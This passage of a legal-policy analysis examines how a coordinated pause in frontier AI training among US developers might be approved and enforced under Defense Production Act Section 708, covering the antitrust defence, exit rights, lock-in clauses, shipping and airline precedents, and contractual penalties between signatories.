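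The nuclear-fuel agreement arose from an executive order that directed the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies. The companies formed a consortium in August 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025). The department published a draft agreement on 17 November and allowed one week for comments, according to its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025). The Federal Register (2025) published the Justice Department's finding on 19 December. In April 2026 the department approved an updated agreement and its plans of action, which allow the companies to coordinate on capacity from mining to reprocessing.

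Trump made the presidential finding for munitions on 11 June 2026. His determination (Federal Register, 2026) cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks, and delegated the power to make agreements to the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said the measure would let suppliers "essentially collude" to solve supply problems, and that he had pushed for it for nine months (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). After the determination, officials and suppliers still had to draft an agreement.

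A sponsor could argue that a pause helps national defence because frontier models threaten military and civilian networks, and only a halt would give developers time to secure them. An opponent could as easily argue that the pause could weaken the country's defence if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not. Section 708 leaves that choice to the President, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a President on defence, but they are also reluctant to extend antitrust exemptions. Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed out that the Supreme Court reads these exemptions narrowly (Kallay (2025), in *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*). A plaintiff could argue that an agreement to produce less was never a defence agreement, and that the government had therefore not approved it "in accordance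 with this section", as the antitrust defence requires.

Approval would also take time. The nuclear-fuel companies waited about four months from forming their consortium to the first finding, even though the President had ordered the agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay could have begun and ended in that time. The defence covers the drafting meetings, but signatories cannot rely on it for the pause itself until the agreement takes effect.

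### What the defence covers

Section 708 originally gave companies immunity for anything they did at the President's request under a voluntary agreement. Toto and colleagues trace how Congress narrowed that protection. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that required companies to prove they had acted in good faith. In 1991 it dropped the good-faith test, which a House report called vague and unreasonably difficult, and adopted the present wording.

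A defence is weaker than immunity because a company raises it after somebody has sued, and then has to prove it. Under subsection (j), the company must show several things:

- It acted to develop or carry out an agreement that the President initiated and officials properly approved.
- The agreement specified the action, or the action fell within its scope.
- The company complied with Section 708 and its regulations, and followed the agreement's terms.
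- The President or a delegate authorised the agreement and actively supervised it.

Even then, the defence fails if the plaintiff proves that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Toto and colleagues argue that this exception could be limited to acts outside the approved agreement whose only purpose was to break the law. On that reading, a plaintiff could not defeat the defence merely by showing that the signatories knew their pause would reduce output. Any pause is meant to reduce output, so a broader reading would leave the defence almost useless here.

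Approval protects a company that keeps its promise against criminal prosecutions, private suits for treble damages and suits under state antitrust law. Approval also changes what a court has to decide. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court refused to let an industry defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. Under Section 708, the President and the Attorney General have already judged whether the restraint is worthwhile, and the court decides whether the company stayed within it.

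The defence arguably doesn't cover claims under state consumer-protection law or claims that the defendant enriched itself unjustly, which lawyers often add to antitrust class actions. Toto and colleagues think courts should extend it to these claims, since plaintiffs could otherwise avoid it by relabelling their case. They quote a federal judge in a pharmaceutical case who refused to let plaintiffs assemble "a hodge-podge of state-law claims" to get round an obstacle in antitrust law. Paid subscribers like those in *Buist* would have good reason to test whether the defence covers such claims.

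Active supervision is another weak point because it depends on the sponsor. If the official in charge loses interest or lacks staff who understand training runs, companies that kept every promise could lose their defence. According to the primer on Mondaq, no published court decision clarifies the protection, so nobody knows how much supervision is enough. Careful signatories would want a detailed plan of action and a written record of the sponsor's decisions.

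Section 708 also gives a company a defence if a customer or supplier sues it for breach of contract. The company can argue that the main cause of the breach was something it did during an emergency to carry out the approved agreement. A developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date might use this defence if the pause made the date impossible to meet. It would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as it could and show that there was an emergency. A pause adopted as a precaution might not meet that second requirement.

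Approval could indirectly help the signatories police one another. If an approved agreement included shared audits, compulsory notices and agreed consequences for defection, the companies could carry out those terms without exposing themselves to antitrust liability. They would still have to write the terms and find a way to enforce them, because Section 708 provides neither.

### What officials can inspect

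Subsection (g) requires the Attorney General and the FTC chairman to monitor whether "the participants are acting in accordance with the terms" of the agreement. Subsection (h) requires signatories to keep records and to agree in writing that these officials and the sponsor may inspect and copy them. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. FEMA's rule requires signatories to keep the records for five years, along with any messages about the agreement that they exchange with each other or with anyone else in the industry.

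These duties could make a secret breach easier to prove. They also partly solve the problem of confidential data. FEMA's rule lets a single company meet the sponsor without the usual public notice if the meeting is only to exchange information and copies promptly go to the Attorney General, the FTC and FEMA. The sponsor may withhold trade secrets from the public, so a developer could give officials its computing logs without showing them to its rivals.

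But the inspection right covers only records "related to the carrying out" of the agreement, and a company that had trained a forbidden model could argue that the logs of that run related to something else. The signatories could close this gap by listing the records in the agreement, including logs from every large computing cluster. Officials must also inspect at reasonable times and on reasonable notice, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. METR's staff inside Anthropic would probably notice an undeclared run sooner than an official who had asked for documents.

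Subsection (g) would also require the officials both to check that the signatories follow the terms and to protect competition and prevent anticompetitive effects. These duties rarely conflict in a munitions agreement, because the companies are supposed to produce more. In a pause, the same antitrust officials would have to make sure that every company held back as much as it had promised, but no more than the agreement required. Antitrust officials have long experience detecting companies that hold back too much, but very little detecting companies that hold back too little.

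If the officials found a breach, they could terminate or modify the agreement. Neither step would force the company to stop its training run.

### What a defector would lose

Suppose five companies have an approved agreement not to train any model above a certain compute limit, and one of them starts a larger run. The run breaks the agreement, so the company could not use the Section 708 defence if somebody sued over it. But a customer or rival would have trouble finding grounds to sue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it applies to agreements and the company acted alone. The company was also trying to build a better product, which antitrust law exists to encourage.

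In the earlier formula, losing the defence counts as a penalty F of about zero. The chance of detection then makes no difference, because even a company certain to be caught would lose nothing it needed. The same is true of a company that leaves openly.

Losing the defence would hurt a company that resumed work but kept coordinating with rivals. For example, two of the five might privately agree to restart training together and hold back the new models until spring. That would be a new agreement to limit output, outside the terms officials had approved, and both companies would face the per se rule, treble damages and possibly prosecution. A defector that settled release dates or divided up customers with the others would face the same consequences. But losing the defence would do little to deter a company that broke the pause alone.

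A secret breach might also expose a company to liability for the months in which it appeared to comply, because the defence requires the company to have followed the agreement's terms and the record-keeping rules. If customers sued all five signatories over improvements that the pause delayed, four could show that they complied, but the fifth could not if it had been hiding a training run. The fifth might then be the only one liable for the original agreement. Participants in an antitrust conspiracy are jointly and severally liable, so the customers could collect the whole loss from that company.

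This could be a large sum. In the earlier worked example, deterring a year-long breach took a $14 billion penalty if the company had a 50% chance of having to pay it. Treble damages would reach that amount if the customers proved a loss of about $4.7 billion.

A company's lawyers could reasonably doubt that this would happen. Subsection (j) applies the defence "to the extent that" each action fell within the agreement, so a court might protect the company's withholding of products as promised and disregard the secret run. Customers would also have to estimate the value of models that nobody had released. The argument works only against a secret breach, because a company that gave notice, left the agreement and then resumed would have complied for as long as it was a signatory.

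Most of the conditions on the defence fall on the companies that keep the pause. They have to maintain the records, admit officials to their meetings and worry about whether the sponsor is supervising properly. A defection could make their position harder. Section 708 requires the participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it, and if the largest developer left, a plaintiff might argue that the remaining group no longer met this requirement. Each remaining company could resume work without needing the defence, but a joint response, such as raising the compute limit, would need an approved term that allowed it.

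### Other forms of approval

The signatories might prefer something quicker than Section 708, such as a business review letter, the Justice Department's written response to companies that ask whether it would object to a specific plan. Toto and colleagues report that the department has never brought criminal charges against a party to such a review, and that judges have dismissed civil cases over conduct within the review's limits. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or states, although courts may find its reasoning persuasive. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

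The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors who slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a special exemption, and many wanted official guidance or prompt business review letters. One panellist warned that if officials approved a restraint because its safety benefits outweighed the harm to competition, they would be doing the balancing that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Officials could comfortably approve shared testing in a business review letter, but a letter approving a joint halt would rest on weak legal ground.

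The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps companies that carry out research or set standards together. If they notify the government in writing, courts judge their venture under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. It might therefore protect joint safety research during a pause but not the pause itself. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit.

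International airline alliances can get stronger protection. The Department of Transportation can give them immunity from antitrust suits when it finds them to be in the public interest, which lets partners coordinate prices and schedules. The department can attach conditions. When it approved an alliance between Delta and Aeromexico in 2016, it required them to give up some take-off and landing slots at Mexico City's airport. In September 2025 it withdrew the approval and the immunity, partly because of the Mexican government's interventions at that airport. Kallay used the case to argue that circumstances change and that officials should keep immunities limited.

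The threat of withdrawing immunity gives a regulator leverage over airlines, because an alliance earns money by coordinating and would have to stop without immunity. In a pause, however, the company most tempted to defect wants to stop coordinating, so withdrawing protection would release that company from the restraint and punish those that wanted to continue. Copying the airline model for AI would therefore give companies immunity without giving the government much leverage over a company that wants to defect.

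A new statutory exemption could give the widest protection, since Congress could extend it to private suits and override state law. Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without violating antitrust law. The broad exemption that AI companies requested, according to Law360, has found little support. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. His argument applies much better to sharing threat information than to a pause.

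| Form of approval | Who could still sue over a pause | Could it cover a pause today? | Does it make a company keep the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 agreement | Anyone, but signatories that complied have a defence to antitrust claims | Possibly, if the President treats the pause as a defence measure | No |
| Business review letter | Private plaintiffs and states | Doubtful, since it would endorse an output restriction | No |
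| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Anyone, because output restrictions fall outside it | No | No |
| Airline-style immunity | Few, if Congress copied the airline model | No, it applies only to air transport | No, though officials can set conditions |
| New statutory exemption | Depends on what Congress writes | No such law exists | Only if Congress adds a duty to pause |

Every entry in the last column has the same cause. Each form of approval gives companies a defense against plaintiffs who object that they cooperated, but a company that breaks the pause is accused of no longer cooperating. Congress could attach a duty and a penalty to an exemption, but the duty would then be what binds the company, and Congress could impose it without an exemption.

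## Can a company leave an approved pause whenever it likes?

Under the current rules, a company can leave an agreement approved under Section 708 whenever it likes, and then resume training without breaking its promise. FEMA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations provides that any party "may terminate his participation in the agreement upon written notice to the sponsor". The company doesn't need a reason or anyone's consent. The rule sets no notice period either, so a company could give notice and start a training run the same day, provided the agreement had let it prepare the run in advance.

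The Energy Department's rule, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), gives the same right to parties who write to the Secretary of Energy, but it covers only agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies. FEMA's rule covers all voluntary agreements, so it would govern an AI pause unless officials wrote a new one.

Signatories who wanted a firmer commitment could not draft the agreement to exclude this right. Both rules void any provision that is "contrary to or inconsistent with them". They also treat every agreement as containing each substantive provision they require, so a company could probably still leave an agreement that had no exit clause.

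### The exit terms in earlier agreements

In August 2020 FEMA published an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. The *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) allowed a participant to withdraw at any point by giving at least 15 days' written notice, "subject to the fulfillment of obligations incurred under this Agreement" before it left. FEMA would tell the other participants the withdrawal date, and from then on the company had to "cease all activities under this Agreement". FEMA's fact sheet for prospective members, *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021), gave the same 15 days and added only that companies would lose the agreement's protection for anything they did after withdrawing.

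The instruction to cease all activities makes sense for a distributor, which must stop coordinating shipments with its rivals once it has left. It would be close to absurd in a pause agreement, where the main activity is holding back, so ceasing it would mean resuming the paused work.

The November 2025 draft of the Energy Department's nuclear-fuel agreement had similar terms. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *DOE Eases Up on Nuclear Pact Paperwork for Emergencies* (2025), a company that left had to cease all activities under the agreement and could not use the antitrust defence for later conduct. Participants also had to attend at least 75% of scheduled meetings and deliver required work on time. The department could suspend a company that fell short, take away its vote or, after at least 15 days' notice, remove it. The department revised the agreement in 2026 and may have changed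 these terms, but the department's rule still lets any party leave by written notice.

Threatening to remove a fuel company makes sense if it joined because it wanted to coordinate. But an AI developer that wanted to leave a pause and resume training could stop attending meetings and wait for officials to expel it.

### Would a lock-in clause be void?

A pause agreement might require its signatories to stay for a year, give six months' notice, or pay a large charge on leaving. No reported case settles whether FEMA's rule would void such terms.

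A company that wanted to leave would rely on the rule's text, which says a party may end its participation "upon written notice". It would argue that a clause making it wait a year or pay billions of dollars adds a condition the rule does not contain. It could also argue that the agreements are called voluntary, and that an exit charge large enough to keep it in would defeat the right to leave just as an outright ban would.

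The other signatories would answer that a right to stop participating does not cancel what a company already owes. FEMA, which administers the rule, put a notice period and a duty to fulfil earlier obligations into its own agreement, so it evidently saw no conflict between those terms and the rule. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rule. On this view, an exit charge is a debt the company took on when it signed and must pay when it leaves.

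The best evidence for the signatories comes from shipping. The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, or VISA, gives the Pentagon access to commercial ships in a war or other emergency. It is a Section 708 agreement governed by FEMA's rule and has been running since 1997. Under the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024), most shipping companies can leave 30 days after giving notice, but they must stay longer if they need more time to finish emergency work that has already begun. Companies that receive certain federal payments "must not withdraw" during the original term of the contract that provides those payments. In September 2024, the Justice Department made the finding needed to extend VISA, whose text included this restriction.

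This precedent has limits. The finding was about whether a less anticompetitive agreement would be enough, not about the lock-in. The lock-in also rests on a separate statute that requires the subsidised companies to make their ships available in emergencies, and a statute overrides an agency's rule. No such statute supports an AI pause.

A notice period of 15 or 30 days for leaving a pause has precedent, and few companies would bother to fight it. At the illustrative gain of $583 million a month, 15 days' notice would cost a departing company about $290 million. Six months' notice would cost it $3.5 billion, enough to justify a lawsuit, and the company would have the stronger argument on the text. A charge that covered a company's share of the audit costs would probably stand, but one big enough to deter it from leaving would be much more doubtful.

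A pause is also hard to fit into the phrase "obligations incurred". In the pandemic agreement, such an obligation might be a shipment of masks that a company had agreed to deliver. A promise not to train large models applies anew each day, and if the whole remaining pause counted as an obligation already incurred, the right to leave would have no effect.

The drafters could get closer to the shipping model by making the commitment shorter and more definite. The agreement could normally be on standby, as VISA is, with no restriction on training. When a model failed a specified test, each signatory would be obliged to halt for, say, 90 days. A company could leave before the test failed or after the 90 days ended, but one that left in between would still have to complete the halt. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which failed tests trigger the pauses. A court would have to accept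 that a company can complete an obligation by doing nothing for 90 days, which seems a modest step from VISA's duty to complete a voyage. The court might still not agree, because the rule mentions no exceptions.

VISA also places some duties outside the voluntary agreement, in a separate contract that each shipping company signs with US Transportation Command, the military body that moves forces and supplies. That contract creates the "legal obligation to perform". Leaving VISA does not end any separate commitment to the Pentagon. FEMA's rule voids provisions "of a voluntary agreement", so it would not obviously apply to a second contract.

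Rival AI developers would have trouble copying this among themselves. A second contract outside the approved agreement would be a private promise among competitors to restrict output, and the antitrust defence would not cover it. If they put the contract inside the agreement to gain the defence, FEMA's rule could void it. A contract between one developer and the government largely avoids the problem, because the developer would make its promise to a public body instead of a competitor.

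### Whether a new rule could drop the right to leave

The right to leave appears in the two agencies' rules but not in the statute. Subsection (h) of Section 708, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, lists eleven things the rules for carrying out an agreement must provide. They cover records, inspections, meetings, representative membership and the government's power to end the agreement, but none of them lets a company withdraw.

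With the Attorney General's approval, a sponsor could therefore write a rule for AI agreements that omitted the right to leave or allowed a fixed term. This can happen quickly. The Department of Energy (2025) issued its rule on 25 August 2025 as an interim final rule, which an agency can finalise before taking comments, and it took effect on 24 September, the day comments were due. Interested persons can also petition for a change, so a developer that wanted its rivals firmly bound could ask for one.

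An agreement that nobody can leave may still be "voluntary" under the statute, though an opponent would argue otherwise. The word can describe how a company joins, just as people enter contracts voluntarily and then have to keep them. VISA supports this reading, since the government has treated it as a voluntary agreement while forbidding some participants to withdraw.

The drafters would also have to deal with FEMA's existing rule, which by its terms covers all voluntary agreements and puts every sponsor under the direction of FEMA's administrator. Otherwise, a departing company could argue that FEMA's rule still allowed it to leave, whatever the AI rule provided. The simplest fix would be for FEMA to exempt AI agreements from its rule. The AI rule would also have to be in force before any company signed, because a sponsor must publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, and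 companies that had already signed could use that time to leave under the old rule.

Removing the right to leave would make a lock-in clause valid, but Section 708 would still contain no penalty for ignoring it. A strict lock-in might also deter the companies whose signatures matter most. A developer that expects to pull ahead within a year will be reluctant to sign for five, and a pause without that developer would be worth little to the others. Renewable six-month terms might keep more developers in the pause than a long term that only the cautious ones accept.

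### What a departure does to the companies that stay

When one signatory leaves, the agreement continues for the rest. They keep the antitrust defence, though losing the largest member could put it in doubt because the group may no longer be representative of the industry. They remain bound until they give notice themselves, which any of them can do the same day. If every company has the same notice period, the first to leave gains only the time the others take to react, plus whatever it prepared in advance.

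The remaining companies have less freedom to react together. Under FEMA's rule, the sponsor must initiate or approve in advance every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and must normally announce it in the Federal Register reasonably in advance. For a closed meeting, the notice can appear up to ten days afterwards, so officials could gather the remaining companies quickly. A plan of action could avoid that delay by setting the response beforehand, for example by suspending the limit for everyone as soon as one company gives notice that it is leaving.

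A departing company may also know which safety tests its rivals' models failed, how much computing power they have and when they planned to resume. Under FEMA's pandemic agreement, a departing participant "will be requested to sequester" competitively sensitive information, which included deleting it unless the company had to keep records. A request is weak protection when the information could help a company decide how far ahead it can get. The company would have less of this information if the agreement let only officials or evaluators see it.

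The other companies could no longer monitor a company that left. Inspectors could still ask for its records from the period when it was a signatory, but not for records of a training run that began after it left, because that run would not be part of carrying out the agreement. A notice period is useful mainly because it gives the remaining companies and the sponsor some days to find out what the departing company intends, offer it changes to the agreement, or prepare their own runs while they can still see its records.

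### The government can end the pause too

The statute doesn't address whether companies may leave, but subsection (h)(9) requires the rules to let either the Attorney General or the sponsor terminate or modify an agreement, in writing, "at any time". Each must first consult the other and the FTC chairman, but doesn't need their consent. Under FEMA's rule, the sponsor also needs FEMA's administrator to agree. None of these provisions requires a reason, a hearing or advance warning to the companies. A new AI rule could not remove this power, because the statute requires it.

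An approved pause would therefore last only as long as both officials wanted it. A new Attorney General who regarded the pause as a cartel could end it with a letter. The Attorney General would first have to consult Ferguson, the FTC chairman who suspected AI companies of seeking barriers to entry, but Ferguson could not end the pause himself.

Termination would affect the companies immediately, because the antitrust protection does not apply to "any act or omission occurring after the time of such termination". A pause consists mostly of omissions, so companies that kept holding back together would no longer have a defence. Each could still decide on its own to wait, but a plaintiff would point out that they had all been holding back by agreement the day before. A careful general counsel would want a record showing that the company had made a new and separate decision, and many would find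 it simpler to resume.

A clause in VISA is meant to let shipping companies keep the antitrust defence when they fulfil obligations they incurred before they withdrew or the agreement ended. A pause agreement could include a similar clause for a short wind-down period, but a clause cannot override the statute, and a plaintiff would argue that protection ended with the agreement.

Officials can also change the terms without ending the agreement. They can loosen a pause on their own authority, but they can tighten it only for companies willing to stay. If they raised the compute limit, conduct under the old, stricter limit would immediately lose the agreement's protection. If they lowered it, a company that objected could leave. Under the pandemic agreement, a participant that said it intended to withdraw over a change did not have to carry out that change in the meantime.

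### Why some shipping companies cannot leave

The shipping companies that cannot withdraw from VISA are in the Maritime Security Program, under which the government pays operators of US-registered ships. In return, federal law requires them to make their ships and related services available to the Pentagon in a war or national emergency, and they meet that requirement by joining VISA. Companies choose whether to take the money, but those that do must accept the emergency commitment.

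The companies receive additional payment if the Pentagon uses their ships. *Title 46* of the U.S. Code, the federal shipping law, sets the terms for a later, similar programme for tankers. When the government calls on a company's vessels, it must pay at least the company's commercial rate for similar services, on top of the regular payments. It must also return the vessels in good order or pay for repairs, but it does not usually compensate the company for lost business. The next section of the law exempts participants from some other shipping rules, such as certain restrictions on ships built or rebuilt abroad.

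VISA also constrains companies outside the Maritime Security Program. A carrier that wants the Pentagon's peacetime cargo must commit at least half of its US-registered capacity to VISA's final emergency stage, and committing more to the earlier stages can improve its chances of winning cargo. These carriers can withdraw from VISA, but their separate contracts with the Pentagon stay in force.

The pandemic agreement paid participants nothing and left them to cover their own expenses, and PolicyRisk's summary of the nuclear-fuel draft describes the same arrangement. A company that left an AI pause built on that model would lose only its antitrust defence, which it would no longer need.

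Paying AI companies enough to stay would be expensive. If each of five developers needed $583 million a month, the illustrative gain for a company that breaks the pause alone, the cost would be about $35 billion a year. The cost should be lower for open withdrawal, since rivals would restart too and competition would reduce the gain. But Congress would still be paying some of the world's most valuable companies to do less, which few legislators would want to defend. The shipping bargain is much cheaper because a carrier that answers the call still earns its usual rates, while an AI developer in a pause gives up the chance to build a better product.

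Benefits other than cash might work better. Following the Pentagon's approach to cargo, the government could reserve some federal AI contracts for developers that had accepted a pause commitment, though this would have little effect on a company that sells mostly to consumers. It could also offer faster permits and power connections for data centres, or federal land to build them on. These would matter to every leading developer, because all of them need more computing power. But they would deter a company from leaving only if it lost them by doing so, and a permit is hard to take back once the data centre is built. Annual access to federally supplied power would be easier to withdraw. Some of these benefits would need new legislation, and Congress could use the same law to authorise the lock-in, which would settle the argument over FEMA's rule.

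The terms would also have to stop a company from returning the benefit to get out of the pause when a breakthrough looked close. The tanker programme is fairly lenient, since the government generally can't require a company to keep its emergency commitment once its operating agreement is no longer in effect. VISA is stricter with companies in the Maritime Security Program, which must remain participants until their operating agreements were originally due to end, even if they give up the payments early.

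## Could the companies bind one another with contracts and bonds?

Section 708 contains no penalty for a company that breaks a pause, but the signatories could write their own. Each could promise to pay the others if it resumed the restricted work, and could deposit money in advance as security. Companies often make such promises, and courts enforce them. But a pause agreement is probably illegal without government approval, and courts do not enforce illegal promises. Approval could remove that obstacle, which is the best argument that it makes a pause easier to enforce, besides protecting the signatories from lawsuits.

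### Why a court might refuse to help

The closest U.S. Supreme Court case is *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959). Kelly, a grower, said that two sellers controlling about 1,000 carloads of onions had threatened to depress prices by delivering them on the futures exchange. To prevent this, Kelly and other growers bought 287 carloads, and both sides promised to keep the onions off the futures market for the rest of the season. Kelly took 50 carloads at $960 each and then stopped paying. When Kosuga, one of the sellers, sued him, Kelly argued that the sale was part of an illegal agreement.

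The Court made Kelly pay, because a completed sale at a fair price was lawful in itself. But it said the promise to withhold onions, if it violated the Sherman Act, "could not be enforced by a court". The lower courts had already rejected Kelly's claim that Kosuga had broken that promise. A pause agreement is much more like the promise to withhold onions than the sale.

The signatories might try to avoid the problem by agreeing to make payments rather than to restrain themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982) suggests this would fail. Kaiser had agreed with a miners' union to pay into the union's welfare funds for each ton of coal it bought from producers that had not contributed to them. It did not pay, and the funds' trustees sued. Payments to a welfare fund are normally legal, but the Court held, six to three, that Kaiser could argue in its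 defence that the clause broke antitrust and labour law. Kaiser's debt "arose from and was measured by its purchases" from those producers, so ordering it to pay would have enforced the restraint.

The Court did not decide whether the coal clause was illegal, but its reasoning applies easily to a pause. A clause charging a developer $19 million (roughly the illustrative daily gain) for each day it trained above the limit would also put a price on competing. The Court added that an illegal promise does not become enforceable once the contract has expired, so the other signatories could not wait for the pause to end and then demand payment.

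### What approval would change

A defector can use this argument only if the pause is illegal. If the President's delegate and the Attorney General had approved the pause under Section 708, the other signatories would argue that the court would no longer be enforcing anything illegal. They could also quote *Kelly*, where the U.S. Supreme Court warned federal judges against refusing to enforce contracts unless the Sherman Act clearly requires it.

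The antitrust defence in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* applies to a "civil or criminal action brought under the antitrust laws" or similar state laws. A suit to collect a payment under a contract is not such an action. Under subsection (a), nothing else in the Defense Production Act creates immunity from the antitrust laws or a defence to an antitrust action. A defector could therefore argue that Congress protected the signatories from antitrust suits over the pause but gave them no right to sue one another over it.

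The signatories probably have the better argument. Courts refuse to enforce illegal contracts in order to protect the public, and here the officials who protect the public from cartels would have found in writing that the agreement was needed. It would be odd for Congress to let companies make an agreement and then let any of them ignore it as illegal. But no published decision interprets the defence, so a company planning to defect might still argue that the agreement is illegal, if only to cause delay.

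Approval would help only with penalties that the agreement or plan of action covered. If the companies set penalties in a side letter, *Kelly* and *Kaiser Steel* would apply in full. Companies that sued would probably also have to show that they had kept the agreement's terms and followed the record-keeping rules, so a defector's lawyers would search their files for breaches. A penalty for withdrawing openly, unlike one for breaching the agreement secretly, might be void under FEMA's rule however the courts ruled on illegality.

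### Who would promise what to whom

The companies could model their promises on Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which all the developers pause similar work and related publications when one of them fails a test. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Who makes a promise | Antitrust risk without approval | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
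| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public may press companies to pause | Low | Nobody |
| Pausing agreement | Each company, to the others | High | The other companies, if the agreement is lawful |
| Mutual auditor | Each company, to the same outside auditor | Lower, but still substantial | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Nobody, because a law or regulation imposes the pause | None for companies that comply | The government |

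OpenAI's charter contains something close to a voluntary promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or say when one counts as close. The promise is too vague for a rival to sue on. OpenAI says it would settle the details in agreements with particular projects, but Felstead thinks those agreements could raise antitrust problems.

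The antitrust analysis leaves out a weakness of the mutual auditor version. If a company broke its contract, the auditor would be entitled to sue but would have lost little. The company's rivals would have suffered the loss but would have no contract with it. The contracts could give rivals the right to sue, or fix a payment for the auditor to collect and pass on to them. Either term would make the separate contracts look more like one agreement among the companies.

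Judges have found similar arrangements unlawful. In *Cravens v. Carter-Crume Co.*, a federal appeals court case, the manufacturers of about 80% of the country's wooden dishes had each dealt with a central company in the 1890s. Charles Cravens, who owned a factory in Kentucky, agreed to close it for a year in return for guaranteed dividends of $9,000. The trial judge saw nothing wrong with his contracts taken alone, but found that together with the other manufacturers' contracts they formed part of an unlawful scheme to keep prices up. The appeals court agreed and read Cravens's three contracts as one.

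Cravens closed the factory as agreed but still could not collect the $9,000. A developer that kept to an unapproved pause in return for money would face the same risk.

An AI auditor would differ from the dish makers' central company, which set prices and existed to limit output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor that used objective tests and had no discretion over the result might help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. He also suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify as a standard-setting body, because federal law applies the rule of reason to such bodies' standards work. Even under that rule, a company would learn whether its contract was enforceable only after a long trial.

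### What a breach would cost

If one signatory to an approved agreement secretly trained a forbidden model, the others could sue for damages, which are meant to put them in the position they would have been in if the company had kept its promise. They would have to prove how much revenue they lost because of the forbidden model. The defector would reply that customers had switched because of its price or salespeople, or because its existing models were already better.

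Owners of buildings that are finished late face the same problem. Harrod, a construction lawyer, notes that they struggle to prove lost revenue because people can dispute whether it was real, what period counts, and whether the owner could have avoided some of the loss. The last question would be awkward in a pause, because the defector might argue that its rivals could have limited their losses by resuming their own work as soon as they learned of the breach. Accepting that argument would penalise companies for continuing to hold back.

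Contract damages might exclude the most serious harm. If the forbidden model were dangerous, it would mainly threaten the public, which is not a party to the contract. The signatories could claim only for their own losses, most of which would come from facing a better competitor.

Liquidated damages would avoid much of this dispute, since the companies would agree on the sum in advance. But courts will not enforce an unreasonably large sum, which they treat as a penalty. The usual test comes from section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. According to the Compute Law Blog, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. The law firm Bracewell (2025), writing about data centre construction, advises companies to describe in the contract how they calculated the sum and to keep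 the supporting information.

Liquidated damages have to track the victims' loss, but deterring a secret breach takes a sum equal to the company's gain divided by the chance that it has to pay. In the worked example, a six-month breach brings in $3.5 billion. If all that revenue would otherwise have gone to the other signatories, they could defend a figure of about $3.5 billion. If the company has an even chance of having to pay, deterrence takes $7 billion, and a judge might well regard the extra $3.5 billion as a penalty. If half the revenue came from new customers, the signatories' loss would be $1.75 billion, a quarter of what deterrence requires.

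The signatories could justify a larger sum by showing that customers who switched to the defector would stay for years. But the defector's gain would grow too, so the gap between the two would remain. The signatories could also argue that their losses are hard to measure, since courts allow more latitude in such cases. It is hard to say how much latitude a judge would allow on a claim worth billions, but expecting one to accept double the estimated loss, to account for undetected breaches, seems optimistic.

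Approval would not remove the rule against penalties. The antitrust defence covers antitrust law, and Section 708 does not address the size of contractual payments. The Attorney General's finding might help a little, because the signatories could show that an independent official had reviewed the clause. But the finding would address whether a less anticompetitive agreement would be enough, not whether $7 billion is a fair estimate of anyone's loss.

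Liquidated damages charged by the day would work much better after a breach is discovered than before. Once an auditor has found a forbidden run, the company is almost certain to have to pay for each further day if the contract is enforceable. A daily charge equal to the rivals' daily loss, up to $19 million at the illustrative rate, might then be enough to make the company stop. To discourage a company from starting a breach, the signatories would also need good monitoring or some other penalty.

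### Ordering the company to stop

The signatories would probably prefer a court order stopping the training run to a payment years later. Such an order is called an injunction, and a company that disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. Judges normally grant injunctions only when money would be an inadequate remedy. The signatories could argue that their losses would be hard to prove and that no later payment would restore their position if the defector gained a decisive lead. The defector would argue that any liquidated damages clause showed the companies had already put a price on a breach.

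An injunction would enforce the restraint more directly than any payment, because a judge would order the company to hold back its product. Without approval, *Kelly* would almost certainly prevent this. Even with approval, a judge might hesitate to stop a run based on contested technical evidence. Judges usually require whoever seeks a temporary order to put up security in case the order proves wrong. If an accused company could lose $583 million from a month's delay, its accusers might have to put up security for a similar amount. That would discourage frivolous accusations, but it might also prevent a smaller signatory from bringing a justified one.

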